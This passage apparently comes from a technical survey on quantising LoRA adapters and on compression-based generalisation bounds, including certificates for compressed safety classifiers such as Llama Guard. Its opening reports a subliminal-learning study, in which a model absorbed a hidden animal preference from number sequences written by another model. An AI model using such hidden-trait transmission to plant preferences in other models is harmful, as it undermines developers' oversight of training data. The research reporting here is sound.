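Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, tested the effect of the errors' direction by rearranging the errors without changing their sizes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on number sequences written by a copy of it that had been instructed to prefer pandas. The model picked up the preference from this seemingly unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. When asked for its favourite animal, it gave "panda" a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for control models trained on neutral sequences.

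Masud and Shefa then quantised the trained models and the controls in the same way and measured how much of the difference between them remained. This measure is the retained gain, with the controls replacing the base model. For one trained model, the difference before quantisation was 53.1 − 17.3 = 35.8 points. The 4-bit method HQQ increased it to 44.0 points (123% of the original), while NF4, another 4-bit method, reduced it to 9.8 points (27%). The two methods' rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%, and both methods preserved more than 99% of the fine-tuning update, measured along its original direction in the weights.

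Next, they shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights. Four shuffles left between 22% and 158% of the original preference. So we can't use noise of a similar size in each layer to predict even whether the preference will become stronger or weaker.

A panda preference learned from text that stated it openly was steadier. It stayed between 98% and 104% of its original strength under the same two methods, and between 64% and 102% with shuffling. But training on the open text stopped after 9 steps, compared with 342 for the number sequences, so a smaller change to the weights might explain the difference. The study used a single harmless preference, and its results may not carry over to skills such as maths.

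Where the error occurs in the network also matters. David and colleagues reduced precision mainly in the early, middle or final third of the layers, keeping the total number of bits the same. At both 0.5 and 1 bit per value, reducing precision most in the final third did the most damage, and spreading the bits evenly worked best. The updates were about the same size at every depth, but their effect on the model's internal state grew towards the final layers. Without evidence about a particular adapter, using the same precision in every layer is safer.

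Curvature explains why weight error is a misleading measure of damage, but it doesn't reliably predict the damage. On Mistral, the curvature formula came close to the measured damage above one bit per value. Below one bit, the weight errors were too large for the approximation to hold, and its predictions were wrong in both size and sign.

### The rate depends on the data and the base model

Adapters trained on the same data can need very different numbers of bits per value on different base models. David and colleagues measured a behavioural rate of 0.41 bits per value for a maths adapter on Qwen2.5-7B, but 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised in maths. An engineer who changes the base model therefore has to measure the rate again.

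Even the order of the datasets can change between models. The team compared maths with two other datasets on seven base models. One of these datasets taught XBRL tagging, the labelling of items in financial reports. Tagging had the lowest rate on six models, but maths had the lowest on Qwen2.5-7B. No property of the data alone can explain this, because it would put the datasets in the same order on every model.

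More varied training data raised the rate when the dataset and base model stayed the same. The rate rose as the number of distinct maths examples increased from 2,000 to 32,000 with the same amount of training, and also when 8,000 examples came from a wider range of original problems.

Other plausible predictors worked poorly:

| Possible predictor | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of distinct examples | Worked within one dataset, but gave the reverse order across datasets |
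| Size of the fine-tuning gain | Weak negative correlation with the rate (−0.31) |
| How poorly the base model predicts the training text | Weak positive correlation (+0.25) |
| Length of training | 16 times as many updates on the same data lowered the rate |
| Weight error at a fixed number of bits | Almost identical for all five datasets tested |
| Curvature | Did not improve the ranking |

The most promising predictor was a statistic that combined the training examples' gradients. An example's gradient is the change to the model that would most quickly reduce the loss on that example, and the statistic is higher when the gradients are large and point in many different directions. Its rank correlation with behavioural rates was high on Mistral-7B (0.92) and moderate on Qwen2.5-7B (0.59). However, it failed on new tests, where the preselected versions of the statistic had correlations of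 only 0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B on new datasets, −0.4 for Qwen3-8B and −0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B.

In a wider search through 46 candidate predictors, a measure of repetition in the training text best predicted rates on an unseen base model. This measure uses no information about the model. Predicting the rate before training remains an open problem.

### Estimating the rate by shrinking the update

After training, a simpler way to estimate the rate is to multiply the whole uncompressed update by a number α below 1 and measure how much of the gain remains. The smallest α that keeps 90% of the gain is called α90.

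Shrinking an update often removes less of its gain than one might expect. If the loss followed a parabola with its minimum at full strength, an update at scale α would keep a share 1 − (1 − α)² of the gain. Half the update would keep 75%, and α90, the scale that keeps 90%, would be 0.68. An α90 below 0.68 means that the update reaches most of its effect at a smaller scale than it would under the parabola.

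One-bit rounding also shrinks the update. The amount is

γ = (one-bit update · original update) / (original update · original update)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Take an update with just two entries, (3, −1). A simple one-bit code keeps each sign and replaces both sizes with their average, giving (2, −2). So γ = (2 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(3² + 1²) = 8/10 = 0.8.

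The compression method that David and colleagues use below one bit removes some of the adapter's rank directions and stores the rest at one bit. Keeping a share p of the directions takes about p bits per original value, and it affects behaviour roughly as if the update had been multiplied by pγ. To keep 90% of the gain, pγ must equal α90, which gives the shrinkability rule:

R*(0.90) ≈ α90/γ

With α90 = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, the estimate is 0.5 bits per value. A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million values, so the compressed file would hold 20 million bits, or 2.5MB. The 16-bit original takes 80MB.

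The estimate takes little compute because finding α90 requires only five scales and 64 held-out examples, and γ comes directly from the weights. The researchers fixed the rule using six adapters from two base models, then applied it to 42 checkpoints from five other base models. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss, was 0.068 bits per value, only slightly better than the strongest alternative's 0.076. The advantage was larger on an archive of 58 adapters from 34 datasets, where the rule's error was 0.105 and the alternative's was 0.177.

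These tests were retrospective because the team formulated the rule after measuring the rates. The rule applies to only one compression method, and its reasoning holds only up to about one bit per value, where every direction is already in use. It is best treated as a first guess. In the example, an engineer could make copies at 0.5 and 0.6 bits per value and measure how much of the gain each retains.

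### LoraQuant and one-bit training

The shrinkability rule treats all of an adapter's directions alike, whereas *LoraQuant* (Mirzaei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives more bits to the strongest ones. It uses singular value decomposition to separate the update BA into directions ordered by strength, and stores the strongest at 2 or 3 bits per value and the rest at one bit. A setting ρ determines where to split them. With ρ = 0.9, the strong group is the smallest one whose squared singular values make up at least 90% of the total. A short optimisation then adjusts each direction to reduce its rounding error.

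The team tested rank-16 adapters on two maths tests, a coding test and a summarisation test. These are the average scores, with bits per value in brackets:

| Model | 16-bit adapter | All at one bit (1.13) | LoraQuant, 2-bit and 1-bit | LoraQuant, 3-bit and 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 36.2 | 20.0 | 31.7 (1.81) | 34.5 (2.50) |
| Mistral 7B | 38.8 | 16.5 | 36.2 (1.97) | 37.3 (2.80) |
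| LLaMA 2 13B | 40.5 | 22.6 | 35.8 (1.81) | 38.1 (2.50) |

The weaker directions still mattered. Deleting them gave consistently lower maths scores than keeping them at one bit.

Mirzaei and colleagues report no scores for the base models, so their results don't show how much of the gain from fine-tuning was retained. David and colleagues measured this for LoraQuant on GSM8K, using their own Mistral adapters. LoraQuant kept 95.4% of that gain at 1.59 bits per value and 99.1% at 2.69 bits.

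LoraQuant's advantage depends on the quality of the simpler method it is compared with. In Mirzaei and colleagues' test, plain 2-bit rounding cut Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 58.8% to 26.1%. In David and colleagues' test, uniform 2-bit rounding kept 98.6% of the gain. The two tests used adapters from different training runs, and they also rounded differently. Mirzaei and colleagues' version set its permitted values from the largest and smallest numbers in each group, so extreme values could make the steps too coarse for the rest. David and colleagues' version left out zero and fitted the scale to each row. Well-designed uniform rounding is worth trying before a more complicated method.

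An adapter can also be trained under the one-bit limit from the start. Park and Lee's method keeps full-precision values during training but computes the model's output using only their signs, multiplied by a learned scale for each layer. Afterwards, it stores just the signs and a few scales. On Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the adapter from 19.7MB to 1.3MB and raised the average score on six tests from 63.7 to about 66.6. On LLaMA-2-7B, the average fell from 42.6 to about 41.8.

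Much of the one-bit adapter's apparent improvement on Qwen came from avoiding damage that the 16-bit adapter caused, so its higher score doesn't mean that it learned more. The one-bit adapter's training loss levelled off at 1.18, compared with 1.02 for the 16-bit adapter. The biggest difference in scores was on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the base model scored 54.3, the 16-bit adapter 43.3, and one version of the one-bit adapter 52.7. Retained gain isn't meaningful on a test where fine-tuning made the model worse, so one would need to measure it on the task in the training data.

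### How much an adapter can hold

The behavioural rate is the number of bits that a learned behaviour needs under a given compression method. An adapter's capacity is how much information training could put into it. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured capacity by training adapters to memorise random tokens. A token chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities takes 11 bits to encode, so a sequence of 64 takes 704. Because the tokens are random, a model can encode the sequence in fewer bits only if training stored information about it. If the trained model needs 200 bits to encode the sequence, the adapter has stored the other 504.

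On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained value, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Adapters of almost equal size stored 3.06 bits per value in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, but 2.03 in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Rank-1 adapters on larger Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per value. All these figures are lower bounds, because the amount stored was still rising when training stopped.

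At 2 bits per value, an adapter with 40 million values can hold 80 million bits, or 10MB, which is four times the size of the 2.5MB file in the shrinkability example. If training had filled the adapter with random facts, no compression method could fit them all into that file. Heavy compression can work for a skill such as maths because the skill may use only a small part of the adapter's capacity.

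Ordinary fine-tuning can store very little about individual examples. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers, using either supervised training or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Both versions reached at least about 94% accuracy. Supervised training stored about 193 more bits specific to its 2,000 examples than control adapters did, and GRPO stored about 57 more.

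The difference was greater for facts that the model could not work out. The researchers planted secret codes in the training data for another task. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. GRPO learns only from answers that the model produces, and the model rarely or never guessed the codes.

The average retained gain can stay high even when the model has lost particular names, codes or rules, because these may make up only a small part of the test. If the fine-tuned model has to recall such facts, the engineer should test them separately. The engineer should also test separately for private information from the training data, since compression may not have removed it.

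## Turning a short description into a generalisation bound

The size of a compressed adapter in bits also limits how far its risk can exceed its empirical risk. If a few bits can describe everything that training changed, training could have produced only a limited number of models, so there was little chance that one of them would fit the sample by luck.

### One model, chosen in advance

Start with a model h that someone picked before collecting the sample, such as the base model. Suppose its loss always lies between 0 and 1, and the n examples are independent draws from the distribution D. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the sample makes the model look better than it is by t or more:

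P(R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

To keep this probability below a chosen value β, set the right-hand side equal to β and solve for t:

t = √(ln(1/β) / 2n)

With n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, ln(1/β) is about 3.0, so t = √(3.0/20,000) = 0.012. If the model misclassifies 6% of the sample, its risk is at most 7.2%, with 95% confidence.

### Allowing for the choice of model

This reasoning fails for a trained model, because training uses the sample to choose the model. Suppose 1,000 judges all decide by coin toss, and we keep the one with the fewest mistakes on 100 labelled conversations. The winner typically makes about 34 mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality with n = 100 gives t = 0.12, which would put the winner's risk at 46% or less, but the true risk is 50%.

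The remedy is a statement that holds for every candidate at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. So we give each candidate h a weight w(h), choosing the weights before seeing the sample and making sure they add up to at most 1. We then let the statement about h fail with probability w(h)β instead of β. The failure probabilities add up to at most β, and the margin becomes

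t(h) = √((ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/β)) / 2n)

For the coin-tossing judges, equal weights of 1/1,000 give t = 0.22. The limit on the winner's risk is now 56%, which is correct. The result holds for whichever candidate training picks, whatever the training method.

Equal weights give a loose bound for neural networks because there are so many candidate models. A rank-16 adapter with 40 million 16-bit values has 2^640,000,000 possible settings. Unequal weights can give a much tighter bound if training produces a model that received a large weight.

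### Code lengths as weights

A code assigns each possible model a string of bits from which a fixed program can rebuild it. The length of that string is the model's description length, and a natural weight is

w(h) = 2^(−description length)

The weights still have to add up to at most 1. Kraft's inequality guarantees this for any prefix-free code, meaning one in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Here is a prefix-free code for four models:

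| Model | Codeword | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 10 | 1/4 |
| C | 110 | 1/8 |
| D | 111 | 1/8 |

The inequality can be proved using a sequence of fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1. The probability that the sequence begins with a given codeword of length L is 2^(−L). The sequence can't begin with two different codewords, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

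Ordinary files don't form a prefix-free code. If every string of one or two bits were a codeword, the weights would add up to 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 2, which is above the limit of 1 for a prefix-free code. The usual solution is to put the file's length before its contents, encoded so that a decoder can tell where the length ends. Lamb and colleagues' version adds 16 bits to a 1,000-bit file.

Since ln(1/2^(−bits)) = bits × ln 2, the final result is that, with probability at least 1 − β and for every model at once,

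R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((bits × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2n)

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* proves its bound in the same way. The description can leave out anything that doesn't depend on the sample, such as the base model, the seed for any random matrices and the decompression program. It must include every choice made by looking at results on the sample. For example, picking the best of eight ranks adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the description.

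### How large the penalty is

With β = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Description length | Added to empirical risk (n = 10,000) | Examples needed to add only 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits (model chosen in advance) | 0.012 | 38 |
| 100 bits | 0.060 | 900 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.187 | 8,700 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.589 | 87,000 |
| 2 million bits | 8.33 | 17.3 million |

A judge with a 1,000-bit description that misclassifies 6% of 10,000 examples has a risk of at most 24.7%. If its description were 2 million bits long, the bound would be 839%, which is vacuous because risk cannot exceed 100%.

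Two million bits is not unusually long for an adapter. The ordinary LoRA adapters that Lamb and colleagues compressed, all of rank 4 or below, took 0.8 to 28 million bits. The 2.5MB adapter in the shrinkability example, which kept 90% of its fine-tuning gain, is 20 million bits long, so it would need about 173 million examples to add as little as 0.2 to the bound. Compression can therefore preserve behaviour well and yet be much too mild to give a guarantee. TinyLoRA's 208 bits would add only 0.086 with 10,000 examples.

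The penalty depends almost entirely on the description's length in bits per example, and it exceeds 1 when that length is more than about 2.9. Halving the penalty takes four times as many examples or about a quarter of the bits.

### PAC-Bayes

The bound above is a special case of PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The general form replaces the weights with a prior P, a probability distribution over models that doesn't depend on the sample. It replaces the single trained model with a posterior Q, a distribution over models that can depend on the sample. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give a standard version, which holds with probability at least 1 − β:

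E[R(h)] ≤ E[R̂(h)] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/β) + 2) / (2n − 1)), with h drawn from Q

The KL divergence here compares two distributions over models, not over next tokens. If Q puts all its probability on one model h, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)). When P(h) is 2^(−bits), this equals bits × ln 2, as before.

A spread-out posterior can reduce the penalty. Suppose 1,024 neighbouring settings of an adapter work equally well, each has a 1,000-bit codeword, and Q picks one of them at random. The KL divergence is then 990 × ln 2, because the 10 bits needed to single out one of the settings no longer count. But the guarantee covers only the average over random picks. Lamb and colleagues keep all the probability on one model so that the guarantee applies to the judge they would deploy. They also replace the square root with a tighter, Catoni-style formula.

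### From image classifiers to language models

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) turned the link between compression and generalisation into a practical research programme in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. They considered a trained network that compresses to q numbers, each with r permitted values. Its description takes q × log₂ r bits, so the bound on the generalisation gap grows as √(q log r / n), where n is the number of training examples.

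Arora and colleagues argued that trained networks compress well because noise added at one layer fades as it passes through later layers. For a 2.4-million-weight layer of the image classifier VGG-19, their theory gave an effective number of weights of about 27,000. But for an earlier layer, it gave nearly six times the actual number. The calculation also left out constants and logarithmic factors, so it showed which layers mattered but did not guarantee any particular error rate.

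*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) proved that a compressed network was wrong at most 96.5% of the time on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. The paper called its bounds "far from tight".

Lotfi and colleagues shortened the descriptions by training only a short vector in a random subspace, the construction that defines intrinsic dimension. They quantised this vector and gave the most common values the shortest codes. Their upper bounds on the error rate were:

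| Images | Earlier method | New method | New method, pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 21.7% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 89.9% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 96.5% | 93.5% | – |

The last column is the closest to fine-tuning because the description covers only the change from the pretrained weights. Describing only that change lowered the CIFAR-10 bound by 23 points.

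Text raised two further difficulties. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* treated each document as one example. And the loss in bits per token has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. The researchers limited it by mixing the model's distribution with a uniform one:

new probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V

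where V is the vocabulary size. With V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, no token can cost more than log₂(50,000/0.1) = 18.9 bits. The square-root term in the bound then has to be multiplied by the width of the range that the loss can take.

For the compression, they introduced SubLoRA, which combines LoRA with a random subspace. Training adjusts a short vector w, a fixed random matrix P expands w into the entries of B and A, and BA then changes the weights. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, from random starting weights:

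| | SubLoRA | LoRA only | Subspace only | Standard training | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound: next token wrong | 96.41% | 100% | 96.52% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Bound: next token not in top 100 | 58.34% | 67.26% | 75.95% | 100% | 99.80% |
| Bound: bits per token | 12.12 | 13.09 | 14.59 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Measured on validation text: bits per token | 10.53 | 11.21 | 13.85 | 4.35 | – |

The SubLoRA model with the best bounds often wrote ungrammatical text.

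The same paper also reports error bounds for GPT-2 fine-tuned with SubLoRA on two yes-or-no language tasks, QQP and CoLA. The bounds were 35.27% on QQP and 38.89% on CoLA when fine-tuning started from pretrained weights. They rose to 71.72% and 53.42% when it started from random weights, both above the 50% error expected from random guessing. As with the image classifiers, pretraining allowed a short description to fit the task better.

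### Counting tokens instead of documents

A collection of text has far more tokens than documents, so a bound that counts tokens has a much larger n. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* made it possible to count tokens by using martingales, which are sequences whose next change averages zero whatever happened before. Tokens depend on the text before them, but the difference between the loss on the actual next token and the expected loss given that text averages zero. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sums of such differences.

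On a dataset of 9 billion tokens, the bound for SubLoRA fell to 10.49 bits per token, but milder compression now gave a smaller bound. Monarch matrices, a less restrictive way of structuring the weights, gave 7.65, and just quantising the published GPT-2 small gave 7.61. The researchers also computed bounds for much larger published models, using 2-bit copies of LLaMA2 and 1.2 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter copy predicts the wrong next token at most 47.50% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter copy at most 58.26%.

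The larger model's bound is looser because its description is ten times as long. At 2 bits per weight, the formula adds roughly 20 points to the larger model's empirical risk and 6 to the smaller model's. The larger model's empirical risk is lower, but only by a few points.

The token-level guarantee covers new next tokens that follow contexts already seen in training, but not new contexts. The researchers argue that many different tokens could follow most contexts, so a model can't do well just by remembering the tokens it saw. They also estimated the loss that the bound covers for GPT-2 models of several sizes, and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak support, since almost any measure that improves with model size would correlate with accuracy here. For a safety judge that will read new conversations, a bound that counts whole conversations as independent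 examples is more relevant.

The chat versions of LLaMA2 had looser bounds than the base versions. The test text was general pretraining text, so this suggests that fine-tuning for dialogue made the models worse at predicting that kind of text. It doesn't show how well they generalise to new dialogues.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the bounds further by replacing the worst-case range of the loss with a term that depends on how much the loss varies. Its bound on the generalisation gap depends on the number of parameters per token, the variance of the loss and the error from quantising at a fixed number of bits. When developers divide a training budget optimally between model size and data, the number of parameters per token stays constant as models grow, while the loss variance and quantisation error shrink. Larger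 models should then have smaller gaps, unlike the LLaMA2 copies, which all shared one dataset regardless of their size.

### Bounds based on rank

Another approach bounds the gap using an adapter's rank, without quantisation. In *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied LoRA with one of its two matrices frozen at random values. They proved that, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap is at most proportional to √(rank/N), where N is the number of training examples, so quadrupling the rank doubles the bound.

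A description-length bound scales in the same way if each adapter value takes a fixed number of bits. The advantage of the rank-based bound is that it covers every adapter in the class, including the uncompressed one. It also rests on more assumptions:

- The network is a multilayer perceptron, a simpler design than the transformers behind modern language models.
- The adapter's values stay below a fixed limit.
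- The examples are independent of one another and of the frozen random matrix.
- The loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the model's output. This excludes the plain error rate, which jumps from 0 to 1.

The constants make the bound vacuous at realistic sizes. Its main term is 24√(qA/N), where q is the number of trained values and A depends on the depth of the network and the size of its weights. A single 4096 × 16 matrix has 65,536 values, so even with A = 1 the term stays above 1 until N passes about 38 million. Park and Lee derive a rank-dependent bound for their one-bit adapters and likewise use it only for its scaling, because its values are not small for large language models.

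Kratsios and colleagues describe their rate as the best possible in N, citing a matching lower bound proportional to 1/√N, but the theorem as printed doesn't establish that match. It shows only that the gap can exceed 1/N. With 10,000 examples, 1/N is 0.0001, while 1/√N is 0.01. In their experiments with CLIP, a model that links images and text, the gap generally grew with rank, but more slowly than their upper bound allows.

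### Which model the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers only the compressed copy, a limit Arora and colleagues pointed out in their own theorem. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended those bounds to the original network.

For an error rate, there is also a simple way to carry the guarantee over. The reference model can be wrong where the copy is right only if the two disagree, so

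reference risk ≤ compressed risk + probability that the two models disagree

Measuring disagreement takes fresh inputs but no labels. Suppose the compressed judge has a risk of at most 24.7%, and the two judges disagree on 2% of 10,000 fresh conversations. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true disagreement rate is at most 3.2%, so the reference judge's risk is at most 24.7% + 3.2% = 27.9%. The bounds on the compressed judge's risk and on the disagreement rate can each fail with probability 5%, so the result holds with 90% confidence.

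An unchanged error rate on the training sample is not enough for this step, because answers to new inputs may still differ.

### Does a short description cause good generalisation?

A model with a vacuous bound may still generalise well. In the GPT-2 experiment, standard training gave by far the worst bound, 70.76 bits per token, but also by far the best result on validation text, 4.35. SubLoRA, which shortens the model's description, improved the bound to 12.12 but worsened the validation result to 10.53.

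The proof doesn't require the model to be simple in any ordinary sense. Before seeing the sample, one could give a large, complicated network a one-bit codeword. If the network then had a low empirical risk, the bound on its true risk would also be low. The guarantee comes from choosing the code before seeing the data, and a short codeword means only that whoever chose the code favoured this model in advance.

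Regularity in the data can still lead to both short descriptions and good generalisation. A network that finds a real pattern can fit many examples with few bits, and the same pattern will help it with new examples. Lotfi and colleagues tested this by shuffling the labels of CIFAR-10, which removes any pattern linking images to labels. A small subspace could no longer fit the training data, and a subspace large enough to fit it took more bits than the data did. Every error bound was 100%. Arora and colleagues trained AlexNet on shuffled labels. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.86% on the validation images, about the same as guessing. With the correct labels, its validation accuracy was 77.22%.

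*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points* provides similar evidence from GPT-2 models trained on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and others random. As quantisation became coarser, accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences, which a model can only memorise.

These results support the claim that a model that fits its data and compresses well will generalise. Lotfi and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the reverse, that a model that generalises must compress well. They also note that their bounds favour models with fewer parameters, although larger models often generalise better.

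### Compressibility as a measure of complexity

If compressibility reflects how much a model has learned from its data, it should agree with other measures of complexity. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a measure from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings compute the same function.

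The measure is the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the set of good parameter settings shrinks as the maximum allowed loss, ε, falls. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss of at most ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight can take any value, and the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. In general, the volume of the set shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so λ is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip.

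Specifying one good setting takes about λ × log₂(1/ε) bits. For ε = 0.0001, this is about 13 bits for the disc and 7 for the strip. A model with d weights should therefore need about

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

before quantisation raises its loss by more than ε. Directions in which the weights can move freely matter most here, and curvature has a smaller effect. This may be one reason why curvature was an unreliable guide to the damage from compressing adapters.

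Urdshals and colleagues tested the prediction on Pythia, a family of open language models, using checkpoints saved throughout training from models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They quantised each checkpoint more and more coarsely until its loss rose by 0.5, which raises perplexity by about 65%. They compared the number of quantisation levels at that point with an estimate of λ. Over a large part of training, the relationship between the two was close to linear (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

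The fit is impressive but leaves some doubt. The researchers excluded some checkpoints from it. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but in the results section the researchers describe a straight line for the number of levels. The true λ is unknown for models this large, and estimates of it depend on the estimation method's settings. Both quantities also rise during training, so they could be correlated without being directly linked.

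In theory, λ also governs generalisation. For Bayesian learning, which averages over all parameter settings according to how well they fit the data, the expected error above the best possible is about λ/n. Ordinary training produces a single setting, so this result doesn't carry over directly. The Pythia models became harder to compress as training went on, even though they got better at predicting text. An earlier checkpoint can therefore have a shorter description than a later one just because it has learned less.

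## Certifying a compressed safety judge

A safety judge is a promising case for a description-length bound. Models such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard can already tell safe text from unsafe, so adapting one to new rules may take only a small change, which can have a short description. Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five such judges and computed certificates for them without holding out any labelled data.

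### The judges and the data

The judges were Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. Each reads a prompt, a response or both, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". The team used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | What the judge classifies | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | Ten open-weight models under attack | Response | 792 | 196 |
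| OpenAI Moderation | – | Prompt | 1,344 | 336 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Mistral-7B | Prompt and response | 28,984 | 1,925 |
| BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B | Response | 300,567 | 33,396 |

The training examples are used to train the adapter and then to measure its empirical risk. The test examples are not used to compute the certificate, only to check how close it comes to the error rate on new data.

### From a trained adapter to a certificate

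The procedure has six steps:

1. Fine-tune an adapter on all the training examples in the usual way.
2. Quantise the adapter's values, in the main experiments to 2 or 4 bits.
3. Write the quantised values, their scales and the random seed into one file. Compress the file with Brotli, a general-purpose lossless compressor, keep whichever version is shorter, and spend one bit recording which it is.
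4. Add the bits that encode the file's length and any choice made by looking at results.
5. Load the quantised adapter into the base model and count its errors on the training examples. This gives the empirical risk.
6. Put the bit count and the empirical risk into the bound.

Unlike the base model and TinyLoRA's frozen matrices, the scales add to the bit count, because they depend on the trained values.

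In the smallest adapters, the scales took up most of the file. These adapters use a version of TinyLoRA in which all the weight matrices in a layer share one short trained vector. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so an adapter with one trained number per layer takes 64 bits at 2 bits per number. A separate 16-bit scale for every layer adds 32 × 16 = 512 bits, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues introduced LoRA-GT, which uses one scale for the whole adapter and needs 64 + 16 = 80 bits.

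A single scale has to suit every layer, which is hard at 2 bits because LoRA-GT's grid is symmetric around zero and so has only three values: −s, 0 and s. Suppose one layer's number is 0.9 and eight others are 0.28. The smallest scale that avoids clipping is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, which turns 0.9 into 0.6 and the others into 0. The squared errors total 0.72. With a scale of 0.35, all nine numbers become 0.35, which clips the largest number badly but reduces the total to 0.34. At 4 bits or fewer, LoRA-GT therefore tries smaller scales and keeps the one with the lowest squared error.

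Steps 3 and 4 add few bits. Encoding the length of an 80-bit file takes 11 bits, for a total of 91. If the engineer tries up to 32 combinations of adapter size and bit-width and keeps the one with the tightest certificate, recording the choice takes 5 more bits. On Egida, those 5 bits raise the bound by about half a percentage point.

### What the Catoni-style bound gains

The square-root bound from the previous section allows for the worst case, in which errors vary as much as coin tosses. A good judge's errors vary less. Over 792 examples, the standard deviation of the number of errors is 14 for a judge that is wrong half the time and 6 for one that is wrong 5% of the time. Lamb and colleagues use a bound that takes advantage of this, proved by Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*. For a single compressed model it becomes

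R ≤ the minimum over λ > 0 of [1 − e^(−(λR̂ + C)/n)] / [1 − e^(−λ/n)]

C = bits × ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/β)

where R is the risk, R̂ the empirical risk and β the permitted failure probability, here 0.05. The number λ sets the balance between empirical risk and description length. In Catoni's original version, one had to fix λ before seeing the sample. This version holds for every λ at once, so one can choose the best value afterwards. The price is the term 2 + √(2n), which adds only a few bits' worth to C.

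An equivalent form is easier to interpret. The bound is the largest R, at or above R̂, for which

R̂ × ln(R̂/R) + (1 − R̂) × ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − R)) ≤ C/n

The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land on "error" with probabilities R̂ and R. The formula rules out any risk R that would make the observed number of errors too unlikely.

With 792 examples and a 91-bit description, the two bounds compare as follows:

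| Empirical risk | Square-root bound | Catoni-style bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.4% | 8.4% |
| 5% | 25.4% | 19.4% |
| 15% | 35.4% | 33.5% |
| 30% | 50.4% | 50.7% |

The gain over the square-root bound is large for a judge that makes few errors. It disappears at an error rate of around 30%, where the extra term loosens the bound by more than the rest of the formula tightens it. Across Lamb and colleagues' adapters, the gain averaged about 1.5 points, far less than the gain from shorter descriptions.

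### Results

LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 comparisons, which covered five judges, four datasets and two kinds of loss. Ordinary LoRA, at ranks 1 to 4, had a vacuous certificate every time. These are the error rates on the smallest and largest datasets:

| Judge | Egida: LoRA test risk | Egida: LoRA-GT test risk | Egida: LoRA-GT certificate | BeaverTails: LoRA test risk | BeaverTails: LoRA-GT test risk | BeaverTails: LoRA-GT certificate |
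|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.7% | 16.8% | 36.7% | 14.6% | 16.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 11.2% | 20.4% | 39.5% | 14.6% | 21.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 8.7% | 17.3% | 36.1% | 14.1% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 11.2% | 14.3% | 38.2% | 14.0% | 18.2% | 20.0% |
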